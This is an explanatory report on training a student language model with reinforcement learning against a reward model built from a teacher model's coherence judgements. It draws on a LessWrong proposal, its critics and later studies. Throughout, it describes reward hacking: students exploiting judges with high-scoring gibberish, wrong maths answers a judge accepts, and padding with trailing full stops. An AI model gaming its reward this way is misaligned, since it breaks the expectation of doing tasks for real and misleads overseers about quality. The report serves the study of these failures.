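# Training a student model on a reward model of a teacher's coherence judgements, and how the student exploits it

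## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Training on coherence judgements teaches one language model, the student, to write by having another, the teacher, judge its text. The student produces strings of text, and the teacher ranks them by how coherent they are. A third model, the reward model, learns from those rankings to score any new string. Training then pushes the student towards high-scoring text. The main difficulty with the method is that the student can raise its score not only by writing better but also by producing text that the reward model overrates.

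In the boldest version of the idea, the student starts from random text. jco (2023) raised it in *Planning in LLMs*, a post of 4 December 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. The post compared language models with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo first studied expert games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. jco asked whether a language model could likewise learn language from feedback alone. Human feedback looked hopeless to jco because there are too few annotators and nobody could rank the gibberish that a student produces at the start. jco suggested that another language model might be able to rank it. If not, the student could begin with very short strings and move to longer ones as it learned to make sense.

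### Tokens, pretraining and rewards

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has about 50,000 entries. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. The computer then generates text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

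Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text. If a model gives three tokens in a row probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it produces that string one time in a hundred. A language model is therefore a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and reinforcement learning researchers call such a rule a policy.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Pretraining sets the weights by next-token prediction. The model processes a huge body of human writing, and at each position the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token the writer used becomes more probable. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. If the token after "the cat sat on the" is "mat", the penalty is 1.61 when the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.2, and 0.69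 when it gave 0.5. The model learns a good deal of grammar and geography without explicit instruction, because they help with prediction. A student's base model is the pretrained model it starts from.

In reinforcement learning, the student produces a whole text and receives a single number, the reward. The algorithm then changes the student's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. The reward is the only training signal, because the student is never shown a correct token to copy or a better text than its own.

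There is no simple formula for rewarding a quality like helpfulness, so developers usually get the reward from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several outputs for the same prompt and rank them. A reward model learns to predict those rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward, since no team of people could read every sample the student produces. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that a language model ranks the outputs. Some developers leave out the reward model and prompt a language model to grade the student's outputs directly. "Judge" here means whatever scores the student during training, whether a reward model or a prompted language model.

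In these terms jco's idea is RLAIF with two peculiarities: the feedback concerns coherence and nothing else, and the student has had no pretraining.

### The objection and the reply

One commenter under *Planning in LLMs* thought that the teacher could probably rank gibberish well enough, but that the scheme would still fail because the student would "gradient-ascend its way to some extremely-specific gibberish attack on the teacher". Training would keep raising the student's score until it produced some odd string that the teacher happened to rate highly. The student would learn almost nothing about the variety of text that the teacher has learned, because its output would have collapsed onto the few things that score well. In Go, the rules determine who won, so a program that finds a strange new way to win has still won, whereas a teacher's rating is only an estimate of coherence and can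 be wrong. The commenter separately asked where any improvement in the student was supposed to come from.

An exploit is an output, or a pattern across outputs, that the judge scores far above its real quality. Over-optimisation occurs when training continues past the point where quality rises with the score. Experimenters cannot detect either from the score alone, because it is high in both cases. They therefore often add a gold judge, which is a stronger judge or an answer key that stands in for real quality and plays no part in the student's reward.

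The reply from jco began with a small test of three strings, each made of ten tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's token list. The third read "AAF disposal catches smells interrogation Pilot muscular feminine ITV spree". To jco's surprise, the strings were not equally bad, and jco ranked the third best, then the first, then the second. ChatGPT-3.5 at first refused to rank them because all three were incoherent. When told to rank them by how close they came to coherence, it also put the third first but swapped the other two. In two further runs, with the strings in a different order, it agreed with jco completely. The sample is tiny, and agreement between one person and one model is weak evidence about a whole training run, but the test makes it plausible that a teacher can find some differences even in random text. jco suggested this is because the token list was itself produced by compressing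 a large body of English, so a random draw yields recognisable words and fragments instead of random characters.

At this point jco added a reward model to the proposal. If the teacher can tell coherent paths through language from incoherent ones, jco argued, then a reward model could learn to predict the coherence of the student's outputs and supply the training signal. jco left open whether the reward model should start from a copy of the teacher, random weights or something else.

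On the main point, jco conceded that the scheme would "most likely lead to the student model exploiting the teacher model". With 50,000 choices at each step, there are about 10⁴⁷ different strings of ten tokens, and jco guessed that the routes to a string that tricks the teacher far outnumber the routes to a robust grasp of language. That seems plausible, but the count alone doesn't settle much. Training moves the student by small steps from what it already writes, rather than picking strings evenly from the whole space, so the result depends heavily on which high-scoring strings lie close to its starting point.

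The reply's one-sentence defence was that there are probably ways to reduce the problem, similar to the precautions that stop RLHF models from straying too far from the base model.

### An earlier form of the worry

The same concern had come up in a discussion of iterated amplification, a scheme in which many copies of a model work together on a question and a new model then learns from what they produce. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, considered training the new model by reinforcement learning, with the reward based on how good the group judges an answer to be. The group judges general quality, of which coherence is at most a part.

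In the comments, Wei Dai asked what would happen if the group's judgement had weak spots and training went on for a long time. Eventually the model would sample an answer that scored well without being good. The update would make that answer more probable, and in the end the model would give it most of the time. This account is more exact than the one on LessWrong because it identifies the step that causes the failure. The model doesn't need to intend to cheat, because the ordinary update reinforces such an answer even if the model samples it only once by chance.

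William_S agreed and mentioned two ways the judge might be made more robust. It could spend more computation on each new answer as the number of samples grows, or it could reject many good answers to avoid accepting any bad ones. Neither had been shown to work. The original post also suggested limiting how far the trained model may drift from the human demonstrations it started with, which is close to the precaution jco turned to nearly five years later.

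William_S added that the problem also arises when the new model learns by imitation. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, rates the danger that a trained system will exploit its helper model as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and only low to medium for imitation. The ratings, which the essay describes as subjective, are the same for both methods on the system's *ability* to exploit the helper but differ on its *incentive* to do so. The two views are mostly compatible, because in William_S's version of imitation the person being imitated may search through many candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score. A model that copies a fixed set of texts gains nothing from fooling a judge, but selecting the top scorer from a large pool favours answers that fool the judge, whichever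 algorithm does the selecting.

### What coherence means

Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit together into something a reader can follow. People easily confuse it with other good qualities of a text, and a judge may too.

A text can be grammatical without being coherent:

> Marta shut the window because of the draught. Copper is a good conductor. They had therefore elected him twice.

Each sentence is correct English. The "therefore" has nothing to follow from, and "they" and "him" refer to nobody.

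Truth is a separate matter again:

> Paris is the capital of Portugal. The Portuguese parliament therefore meets there, and visitors to Paris can watch its debates from the gallery.

This is easy to follow, and the second sentence would be reasonable if the first were true. A perfect judge of coherence should therefore give it a high score.

Nor does coherence make a text useful. Suppose someone asks how to stop a tap from dripping and gets this answer:

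When a tap drips, water falls into the basin one drop at a time and runs down the drain.

The answer is coherent and even true, and the tap still drips.

In the strict sense, a student exploits a coherence judge when it writes text that scores high on coherence but isn't coherent. Fluent falsehoods don't necessarily qualify, because they may be coherent, and coherence is what the student was rewarded for. The distinction is harder to draw at the bottom of the scale. Ten random tokens have no argument or story to hold together, so when jco asked ChatGPT to rank such strings by "the coherence of the English language", the model was probably ranking something closer to resemblance to English. A student could get its early rewards for that resemblance well before it wrote anything a reader could follow.

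### Measuring distance from the base model

Keeping a student near its base model requires some measure of how far it has moved. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π(*x*) for the probability that the student gives to an output *x*, and π₀(*x*) for the probability that the base model gives to it. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*x*) ln [π(*x*) / π₀(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The logarithm measures how much more probable an output is under the student than under the base model, and the formula averages this over the student's own outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and otherwise positive.

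Suppose that only two words can follow "The kettle is", and that the base model gives "boiling" a probability of 0.9 and "purple" a probability of 0.1. If training moves the student to 0.5 for each, the divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

Other students would end up at other distances:

| Student's probability of "boiling" | Student's probability of "purple" | KL divergence from the base model (nats) |
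|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.511 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.303 |

A student that always writes "boiling" has diverged very little from the base model, which nearly always wrote that anyway. A student that always writes "purple" has diverged more than twenty times as much. If the judge overrated purple kettles, a deduction from the reward in proportion to the divergence (a KL penalty) would make exploiting that error much less rewarding. The protection is indirect, though, because the divergence measures how improbable an output is under the base model rather than how bad it is. An exploit that the base model already produces fairly often incurs only a very small penalty.

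### Random and pretrained starts

A student with random weights begins by writing strings much like the three in jco's test, and it has to learn everything about language from the score. A pretrained student can already write, so the score only has to shift probability among texts it sometimes produces. Arguments and results about one kind of student often don't apply to the other.

One difference is how much the student can learn from the reward at the start of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves a result about RLHF that applies to reward models in general, not coherence in particular. If the rewards for a student's outputs barely vary, the training objective is nearly flat, and even a perfectly accurate reward model trains the student very slowly. A student that writes only gibberish seems likely to have this problem, since nearly all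 its strings could score close to the bottom. The differences that ChatGPT found among jco's strings suggest that the objective isn't perfectly flat, but they don't show that increasing the reward would move the student towards language.

Another commenter, faul_sname, made the related argument that a model can improve itself only if it can tell good outputs from bad ones and sometimes produces a good one. The commenter ruled out a process that uses no human data at all, even to train the first judge. The LessWrong proposal does use human data, since its teacher was trained on plenty of human text. But its student was trained on none, and for a long time it may produce nothing good for the judge to reward.

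The starting point matters most for the precaution in jco's reply, which depends on having a base model worth staying close to. A student with random weights has no such model. Its starting policy spreads probability roughly evenly over 50,000 tokens, so each token has a probability of about 1 in 50,000. A student that learns to write one fixed ten-token string every time has moved 10 × ln 50,000, or about 108 nats, from that policy, whether the string is a sensible sentence or nonsense that the judge wrongly rates as coherent. A penalty on that distance would discourage learning to write just as much as it discouraged exploiting the judge.

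The penalty could measure the student's distance from another model that already writes well, perhaps the teacher. But that would pull the student towards the teacher's probabilities, and the student would learn much of its language by imitation, which isn't what jco originally proposed. RLHF in practice starts with a pretrained student, so experience with it applies directly to pretrained students and only by analogy to untrained ones.

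## Turning the teacher's judgements into a reward model

To build a reward model, developers choose a set of texts, prompt the teacher to judge them, record its judgements as numbers, train the reward model to predict those numbers, and test it on judgements they kept out of training.

The best-documented early example is Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts. The teacher judged the overall quality of the summaries, with coherence as one of the criteria. Earlier work on RLAIF had mixed human and AI preferences, but this project used AI preferences alone and compared the outcome with RLHF. Human raters preferred the RLAIF student's summaries to those of the same model before reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the RLHF student. The two students tied when raters compared them directly.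 However, both had learned to write longer summaries, and adjusting for length cut the figures to 59% and 61%.

### Prompting the teacher

The teacher compared pairs of summaries from an OpenAI dataset of about 92,000 comparisons. Each prompt contained instructions, a post and its two summaries, and ended with "Preferred Summary=", which the teacher had to complete with "1" or "2".

Lee and colleagues tried two sets of instructions. In the short one, they asked only which summary was better. In the detailed one, they defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They counted a summary as coherent if it was "easy to understand when read on its own and free of English errors", and added that being understandable was generally more important than grammar. The teacher still gave a single verdict on all four criteria, so nobody can tell from the labels how much coherence mattered.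 Their prompts for the other tasks, helpful and harmless dialogue, didn't mention coherence.

With the short instructions, the teacher agreed with human preferences on 76.1% of pairs. The detailed instructions raised this to 77.4%, and asking the teacher to write out its reasoning first raised it to 78.0%. Human raters agree with one another on 73–77% of pairs in the same dataset, but this comparison probably favours the teacher, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human rater was confident.

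A prompt can also cover coherence alone. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) includes a prompt for scoring how well a response is structured and organised, from 0 to 5. The judge sees the response without the question, which makes it harder to reward usefulness by mistake, but the judge also can't tell whether the response is off topic.

The order of the two texts affects the teacher's verdict. When Lee and colleagues swapped the summaries and asked again, their largest teacher chose the same position both times, and so a different summary, for 18% of pairs. Their smallest teacher did so for 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary and the smallest nearly always chose the second.

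They corrected for this by asking the teacher about each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2", rather than recording only its final answer. If the teacher prefers text *a* with probability 0.9 when *a* comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, the label is 0.8. A teacher that always gave the first position 0.9, whatever the texts were, would produce a label of 0.5, which means no preference. Averaging therefore stops a constant order bias from producing wrong labels, but if the teacher has no preference between two texts, the label won't show one either.

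### From preferences to scores

The student's training needs a score for each single text, whereas these labels concern pairs. Developers usually connect the two with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the reward model's scores for two texts, then

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as *a*'s lead grows.

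Write *p* for the teacher's probability that *a* is better and *q* for the reward model's prediction from the formula. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

When the teacher picks *a*, *p* is 1 and the loss becomes −ln σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), the form that most reward modelling uses. For any other *p*, the loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If the teacher prefers *a* with probability 0.8, the target score difference is therefore ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

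| Score difference | Predicted probability that *a* is better | Loss with a label of 0.8 | Loss with the label rounded up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.649 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.007 | 0.007 |

With the label of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is 1.39. If the label is rounded to 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training on this pair would keep pushing the scores apart. Keeping the teacher's probabilities stops the reward model from turning a mild preference into a huge difference in reward.

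The formula also predicts the results of comparisons the teacher never made. If the teacher prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, each with probability 0.8, then *a* should score 2.77 above *c*, and the reward model will predict that *a* beats *c* 94% of the time. This prediction will be wrong if the teacher's preferences don't follow the formula.

Only differences between scores matter here. Adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 doesn't mean a text is coherent. A reward model that learned only from comparisons of gibberish could still score some gibberish far above the rest.

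The preferences among gibberish may also be weak. ChatGPT-3.5 ranked jco's three random strings three times and swapped the lower two once. If its real probability of giving the more frequent order were two-thirds, the target difference would be ln 2, about 0.69, or half the difference in the example above. Three runs are far too few to establish that probability. jco also changed both the order of the strings and the wording of the request, so the swap could have come from either change or from random sampling.

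### Scoring one text at a time

The teacher can instead give each text its own score, which researchers call pointwise scoring. In a second version of their method, Lee and colleagues asked a language model to rate a summary's quality from 1 to 10. They took the probability of each possible score and computed the average,

*s* = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to scores of 6, 7 and 8, the expected score is 7.1. Another text might get probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, for an expected score of 7.3. The most likely score is 7 in both cases, so a student trained on that number alone would get no extra reward for the second text.

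A yes-or-no question works similarly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) gave a judge a solution to a school maths problem and asked "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes". The same design would work with a question about coherence.

To train a reward model on pointwise scores, developers usually minimise the squared difference between its output and the label. Some of these models predict several qualities at once. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a dataset with separate ratings for coherence, correctness, verbosity and other qualities. Such a dataset suits a coherence reward better than the single verdicts in the Google project, because developers can use the coherence rating alone.

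Pointwise scores have the advantage of a fixed scale, but they can cluster. A teacher might well give every random string the lowest score, leaving the student nothing to learn from. A pairwise prompt forces the teacher to choose between two strings, although the choice may mean little.

### A trained reward model or the teacher itself

Once the teacher can score single texts, developers could skip the reward model and have the teacher score everything the student writes. The choice between the two affects cost, speed and how easily the student can exploit the model that scores it.

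The cost depends on how many times the teacher is queried. Labelling 92,000 pairs in both orders takes 184,000 queries. The Google student trained on roughly 117,000 posts and went through them eight times, which comes to more than 900,000 summaries if it wrote one per post each time. Querying the teacher about each summary would take about five times as many queries. A reward model also has to process every summary, but it can be much smaller than the teacher. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label from GPT-4 cost 6 cents at 2023 prices, against 67 cents for a human label.

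Querying the teacher directly is slower than using a reward model if the teacher is large, because the student's training has to wait for the teacher's scores. With a small teacher, querying directly is faster because it avoids the labelling round and the training of a reward model.

A reward model also goes stale as the student's writing changes, because it learned from texts that the student, or models like it, wrote before training. Lee and colleagues compared two students trained on judgements from the same small model, one through a reward model and the other through direct scores. Human raters preferred the directly scored student's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after an adjustment for length. The researchers suspected that staleness was part of the reason, along with information lost in training the reward model. But the reward model's judgements came from pairwise prompts and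 the direct scores from pointwise ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate either cause.

However, querying the teacher directly doesn't prevent exploitation. When Rentschler and Roberts trained a student for long enough, the probability of "Yes" kept rising while the share of correct answers collapsed. The student found wrong answers that the judge accepted, even though the experiment had no reward model that could become outdated.

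A trained reward model can also be at least as accurate as a large prompted model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested judges mostly by asking them to pick the best of four responses. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%. The test covered areas such as factual accuracy, maths and safety, but had no category for coherence.

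Some developers now combine the two approaches by training a language model to write out an evaluation before it gives a verdict. The usual training rewards only a correct verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses human annotators' short explanations of why one response was better. On subjective tasks, where much depends on which criteria the judge picks, the resulting judges beat conventionally trained ones by 2 to 9 percentage points. Judging coherence is probably subjective too. But if the teacher wrote the explanations, the judge would learn the teacher's mistaken criteria along with its good ones.

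### Distilling judgements, and whose texts to label

Distillation means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. A reward model distils the teacher's judgements rather than its writing. It can learn them only from texts that the teacher has labelled, so developers have to decide whose texts the teacher will label.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, tested this on school maths problems, judging solutions for correctness. They considered a teacher's direct ratings too unreliable, so they had the teacher solve each problem several times and counted an answer as correct if it came up in more than 70% of the attempts. They then marked the student's solutions against that answer and trained a reward model on the results.

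Their smallest student solved 61.41% of the test problems without a reward model, 62.85% with one trained only on the teacher's solutions, and 64.06% with one trained mainly on the student's own solutions. The researchers attribute the difference between the two reward models to the teacher writing differently from the student, so that a reward model trained only on the teacher's solutions has to score unfamiliar text. This is plausible, but the better reward model also had an extra term in its loss, and the differences are small.

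The lesson about whose texts to label should also apply to coherence, but the voting method can't be used because a story has no final answer on which several attempts could agree. A coherence reward model therefore has to rely on the teacher's direct judgements, which Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Where the reward model should start

jco left the reward model's starting point open. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace the layer that produces token probabilities with one that produces a single number, and train the result on the labels.

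Starting the reward model from random weights makes little sense with this amount of data. A plain choice between two texts carries at most one bit of information, so 92,000 choices carry at most 11.5 kilobytes. The reward model would have to learn both English and what makes it coherent from that. Labels that are probabilities carry somewhat more information, but far less than a model gets from pretraining.

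A reward model initialized as a copy of the teacher would start with everything the teacher has learned about language, but it would take about as much compute to run, so using it in place of the teacher would save little.

That leaves the student or another small pretrained model as the starting point for the reward model. Lee and colleagues compared reward models started from the student's initial weights with ones started from the same model before it had learned to summarise. Those started from the student's weights agreed with human preferences slightly more often when trained on AI labels (74.2% against 73.0%) and slightly less often when trained on human labels (78.7% against 79.3%). Both differences are too small to say much about which starting point is better.

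The choice among pretrained models matters more. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 different starting models and found that the best model of a given size beat the popular Llama 3 models by 3% to 14%. In a separate comparison, a version of Llama already trained on example responses gave a reward model 15.5% better than plain pretrained Llama did. Further alignment training of the starting model then made the reward model 3% to 5% worse. All these figures are for general quality on a standard test.

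Malik and colleagues found that a student can end up much worse if its reward model comes from a different model family, even when that reward model has a high test score. A single reward model may not suit every student either. Razin and colleagues proved that the student's starting policy can determine which of two reward models raises true quality faster.

For a pretrained student, the usual practice is to start the reward model from the student itself or a close relative that has had some training on example responses. This doesn't help with jco's untrained student, because a copy of it would have random weights. Its reward model would have to start from the teacher or another pretrained model.

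### How reliable coherence labels are

A reward model can be better than its labels only by luck or by averaging out their noise. People can agree fairly well on coherence, but how well depends on the rating procedure. *COHESENTIA* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023) collected 500 short stories by versions of GPT-3 and had people score each one for coherence. In one procedure, raters read the whole story and gave it a score from 0 to 100. In the other, they judged it sentence by sentence, gave reasons for any problem and only then scored the whole. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the first procedure and 0.86 for the second.

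The reasons fell into three groups: a sentence didn't connect with its neighbours, contradicted earlier sentences or common knowledge, or had nothing to do with the story. Stories with more connection problems tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.81). The correlation was weaker for contradictions (−0.63) and irrelevance (−0.44), though irrelevance was also less common, which may explain part of the difference. If a teacher shared this emphasis, its student could earn more reward by connecting sentences smoothly than by avoiding contradictions.

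Averaging several people's ratings makes them more reliable. In the more recent *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated the coherence of language models' interpretations of what someone had said. One rater's scores had a reliability of 0.492, where 1 is perfect, while the averaged scores reached 0.744. Averaging works less well with a single teacher, whose mistakes may be the same each time. When Lee and colleagues averaged the verdicts from 16 samples of the teacher's reasoning, agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. The samples were more random than the single line of reasoning they replaced, and the researchers suspected they were also worse.

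Early language models were poor at scoring whole texts. GPT-3.5, without special training, sorted Maimon and Tsarfaty's stories into five coherence classes with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 23–24%. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. GPT-3.5 did much better at judging whether individual sentences were coherent, with an F1 of 72%. This suggests having the teacher work through a text sentence by sentence, much as the more consistent human raters did.

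Newer models still had trouble with contradictions between passages that were far apart. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used 25 pairs of stories, each pair identical except for one passage that made a later event fit or clash. In the title's example, a committed vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. Six open models rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was best at telling the versions apart, giving the coherent stories 6.47 on average and the contradictory ones 4.61. A smaller Qwen model gave them 6.63 and 6.61. The stories are few and artificial, and stronger models may well do better, but a reward model trained on that Qwen model's ratings would learn almost nothing about such contradictions.

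The models' internal activations did reflect the clash. A simple classifier could use the activations just after the clashing sentence to tell the two versions apart 80% to 96% of the time, though this fell to between 60% and 82% by the end of the story. Like this classifier, a reward model turns internal activations into a single number, usually at the end of the text. It might therefore detect some contradictions that the teacher's ratings miss, but only if its training labels reward it for doing so, and labels from those same ratings mostly wouldn't.

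### What a held-out test can miss

Developers normally check a reward model on labels it didn't see in training. Agreement with the teacher's held-out labels shows how well it has learned to copy the teacher, and agreement with human labels shows how well its judgements match people's. Neither predicts the student's quality very well. In the Google project, labels from the short prompt produced a reward model that matched 77.9% of human preferences, against 74.2% for labels from the detailed prompt with written reasoning. Yet when Lee and colleagues trained a student on each reward model, people preferred the summaries from the detailed-prompt student 59% of the time.

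A larger problem is that held-out texts normally come from the same source as the training texts. Suppose a reward model is right about ordinary writing but greatly overrates one text in a million. A test with 5,000 pairs contains 10,000 texts, so it has about a 1% chance of including one of these. If it did, the mistake would lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. A student that learned to write only such texts would get a high reward for all its output, and the reward model's test score wouldn't change.

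The available tests of coherence judges are especially unlike this situation. Maimon and Tsarfaty corrected the grammar and punctuation of their stories before anyone rated them, and de Langis and colleagues used carefully constructed stories. Neither set contains text from a student trained against a coherence judge. The only human ranking of the random strings that jco's student would start from is jco's own.

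Even after fairly mild training, the students in the Google project often ended their summaries with unnecessary full stops or spaces, whether they had learned from human or AI preferences. The accuracy figures did not show this problem. Lee and colleagues thought the students might be exploiting the reward models, and removed these characters before showing the summaries to human raters.

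## Training the student on the coherence score

Once the judge can score any single text, training repeats a cycle in which the student writes several outputs for a prompt, the judge scores them, and the algorithm updates the student's weights.

### One training step

A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, used it to train a story writer. For each prompt the student samples a group of outputs, and the algorithm converts each score into an advantage:

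advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four outputs score 2, 2, 3 and 7. The average is 3.5. The squared distances from it are 2.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 12.25, which average 4.25, so the standard deviation is √4.25, or about 2.06. The advantages are about −0.73, −0.73, −0.24 and 1.70.

The algorithm then changes the weights:

new weights = old weights + η × average of [advantage × ∇ ln π(*x*)].

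Here π(*x*) is the probability the student gives to output *x*, and ∇ ln π(*x*) is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the step size. Each output moves the weights along its ∇ ln π(*x*) if its advantage is positive, and in the opposite direction if its advantage is negative.

The judge scores each output as a whole, so every token in it gets the same advantage. If a story with a good opening and a muddled ending scores above average, training makes both parts more probable. The algorithm can separate their effects only over many samples, as similar openings appear with better endings.

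Subtracting the average mainly reduces noise. With raw scores of 2, 2, 3 and 7 as weights, the update would try to raise the probability of all four outputs, including the two worst. The best output would still end up most likely in the long run, since probabilities have to sum to one, but progress would depend much more on which outputs the student happened to sample.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on what the scores measure. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) runs the same procedure with random rewards. *Shop-R1* (2025) shows that adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. This suits a reward model trained on comparisons, whose scores have no fixed zero. But it also means that small differences between four texts' scores can count as much as large ones. For example, scores of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07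 produce the same update as 2, 2, 3 and 7.

Many experiments use an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a prediction from a second network instead of the group average. Both algorithms also use clipping. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction until the student has written new outputs. This limits how much one batch can change the student.

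### When the judge gets one output wrong

Suppose the output that scored 7 was really the worst of the four and deserved a 1.

| Output | Judge's score | Advantage | Accurate score | Advantage with accurate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.73 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −0.73 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | −0.24 | 3 | 1.41 |
| D | 7 | 1.70 | 1 | −1.41 |

With the judge's scores, the update makes D more probable and A, B and C less probable, whereas accurate scores would make C more probable and D less probable.

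The advantages in a group sum to zero, so when only one output is above average, its advantage is equal in magnitude to all the others combined. The judge made one mistake in four, but that mistake determined the direction of the whole update.

The size of the judge's mistake hardly changes the advantage. If the judge had given D a score of 700, its advantage would have been 1.73 instead of 1.70. A single high scorer in a group of *G* outputs gets an advantage of √(*G* − 1) when the other scores are equal, which is 1.73 for a group of four and 2.65 for a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore limits the effect of one extreme score, but that score still dominates its own group.

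One bad update does little harm because the learning rate is small. If the judge's mistakes were random, later updates would mostly cancel them. But if the judge always scores a certain kind of text too high, each update makes the student more likely to write that kind of text again.

### Why a random start stalls

If all four outputs score zero, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the weight update. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

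*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves this for any group with equal rewards. It also calculates how often a group is useful when each output simply succeeds or fails. If the student succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *G* outputs contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*,

which is about *Gp* when *p* is small. With groups of eight and one success in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups teach the student anything.

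A student with random weights would succeed far less often than one time in a thousand. Suppose, generously, that 100 of the 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would make sense at each position. The probability that ten random tokens all make sense is then (1/500)¹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷. For two tokens it is 1 in 250,000, so a large training run could produce some sensible pairs. This is a good argument for jco's suggestion of starting with very short strings.

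The same difficulty occurs in other tasks. *GanitLLM* (2026), a project on Bengali maths problems, calls it the cold-start problem and reports that ordinary GRPO stagnated on the harder of two test sets. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), models did worse the more problems they failed on every attempt (a correlation of −0.86). In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), agents in a simple grid world earned a reward only for succeeding. The pretrained agents learned the task, but those that started from scratch never did.

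Easier tasks can get training started, but only if they teach the right skill. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found one, so ordinary training failed. Three methods designed to help when rewards are rare or hard to attribute to particular steps also failed. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large ones too.

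Other easy graphs didn't help. With two long branches, the model learned to check only two branches before answering. With five very short branches, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to search.

A student that starts with two-token strings could run into the same trouble. It would learn which words can stand next to each other, but this might carry over only to sentences and not to paragraphs, where most coherence problems arise.

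A coherence reward model trained on comparisons would rarely give two random strings exactly the same score, and GRPO scales even tiny differences up to full-sized advantages. Training would therefore change the student's weights, but it would do so based on the reward model's unreliable rankings of gibberish.

### Coherence rewards before language-model teachers

Researchers rewarded coherence well before language models could judge it. They used small networks trained on real text, and they always started with a pretrained student.

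Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, trained a student network to write recipes from a title and a list of ingredients. Their "neural teachers" (judges, in this report's terms) learned to distinguish a recipe's sentences in the right order from the same sentences in reverse. A generated recipe earned more reward the more it resembled the human-written recipe in its proper order, and less the more it resembled the reversed version. The algorithm compared each sampled recipe with the one the student wrote when it always chose its most probable word.

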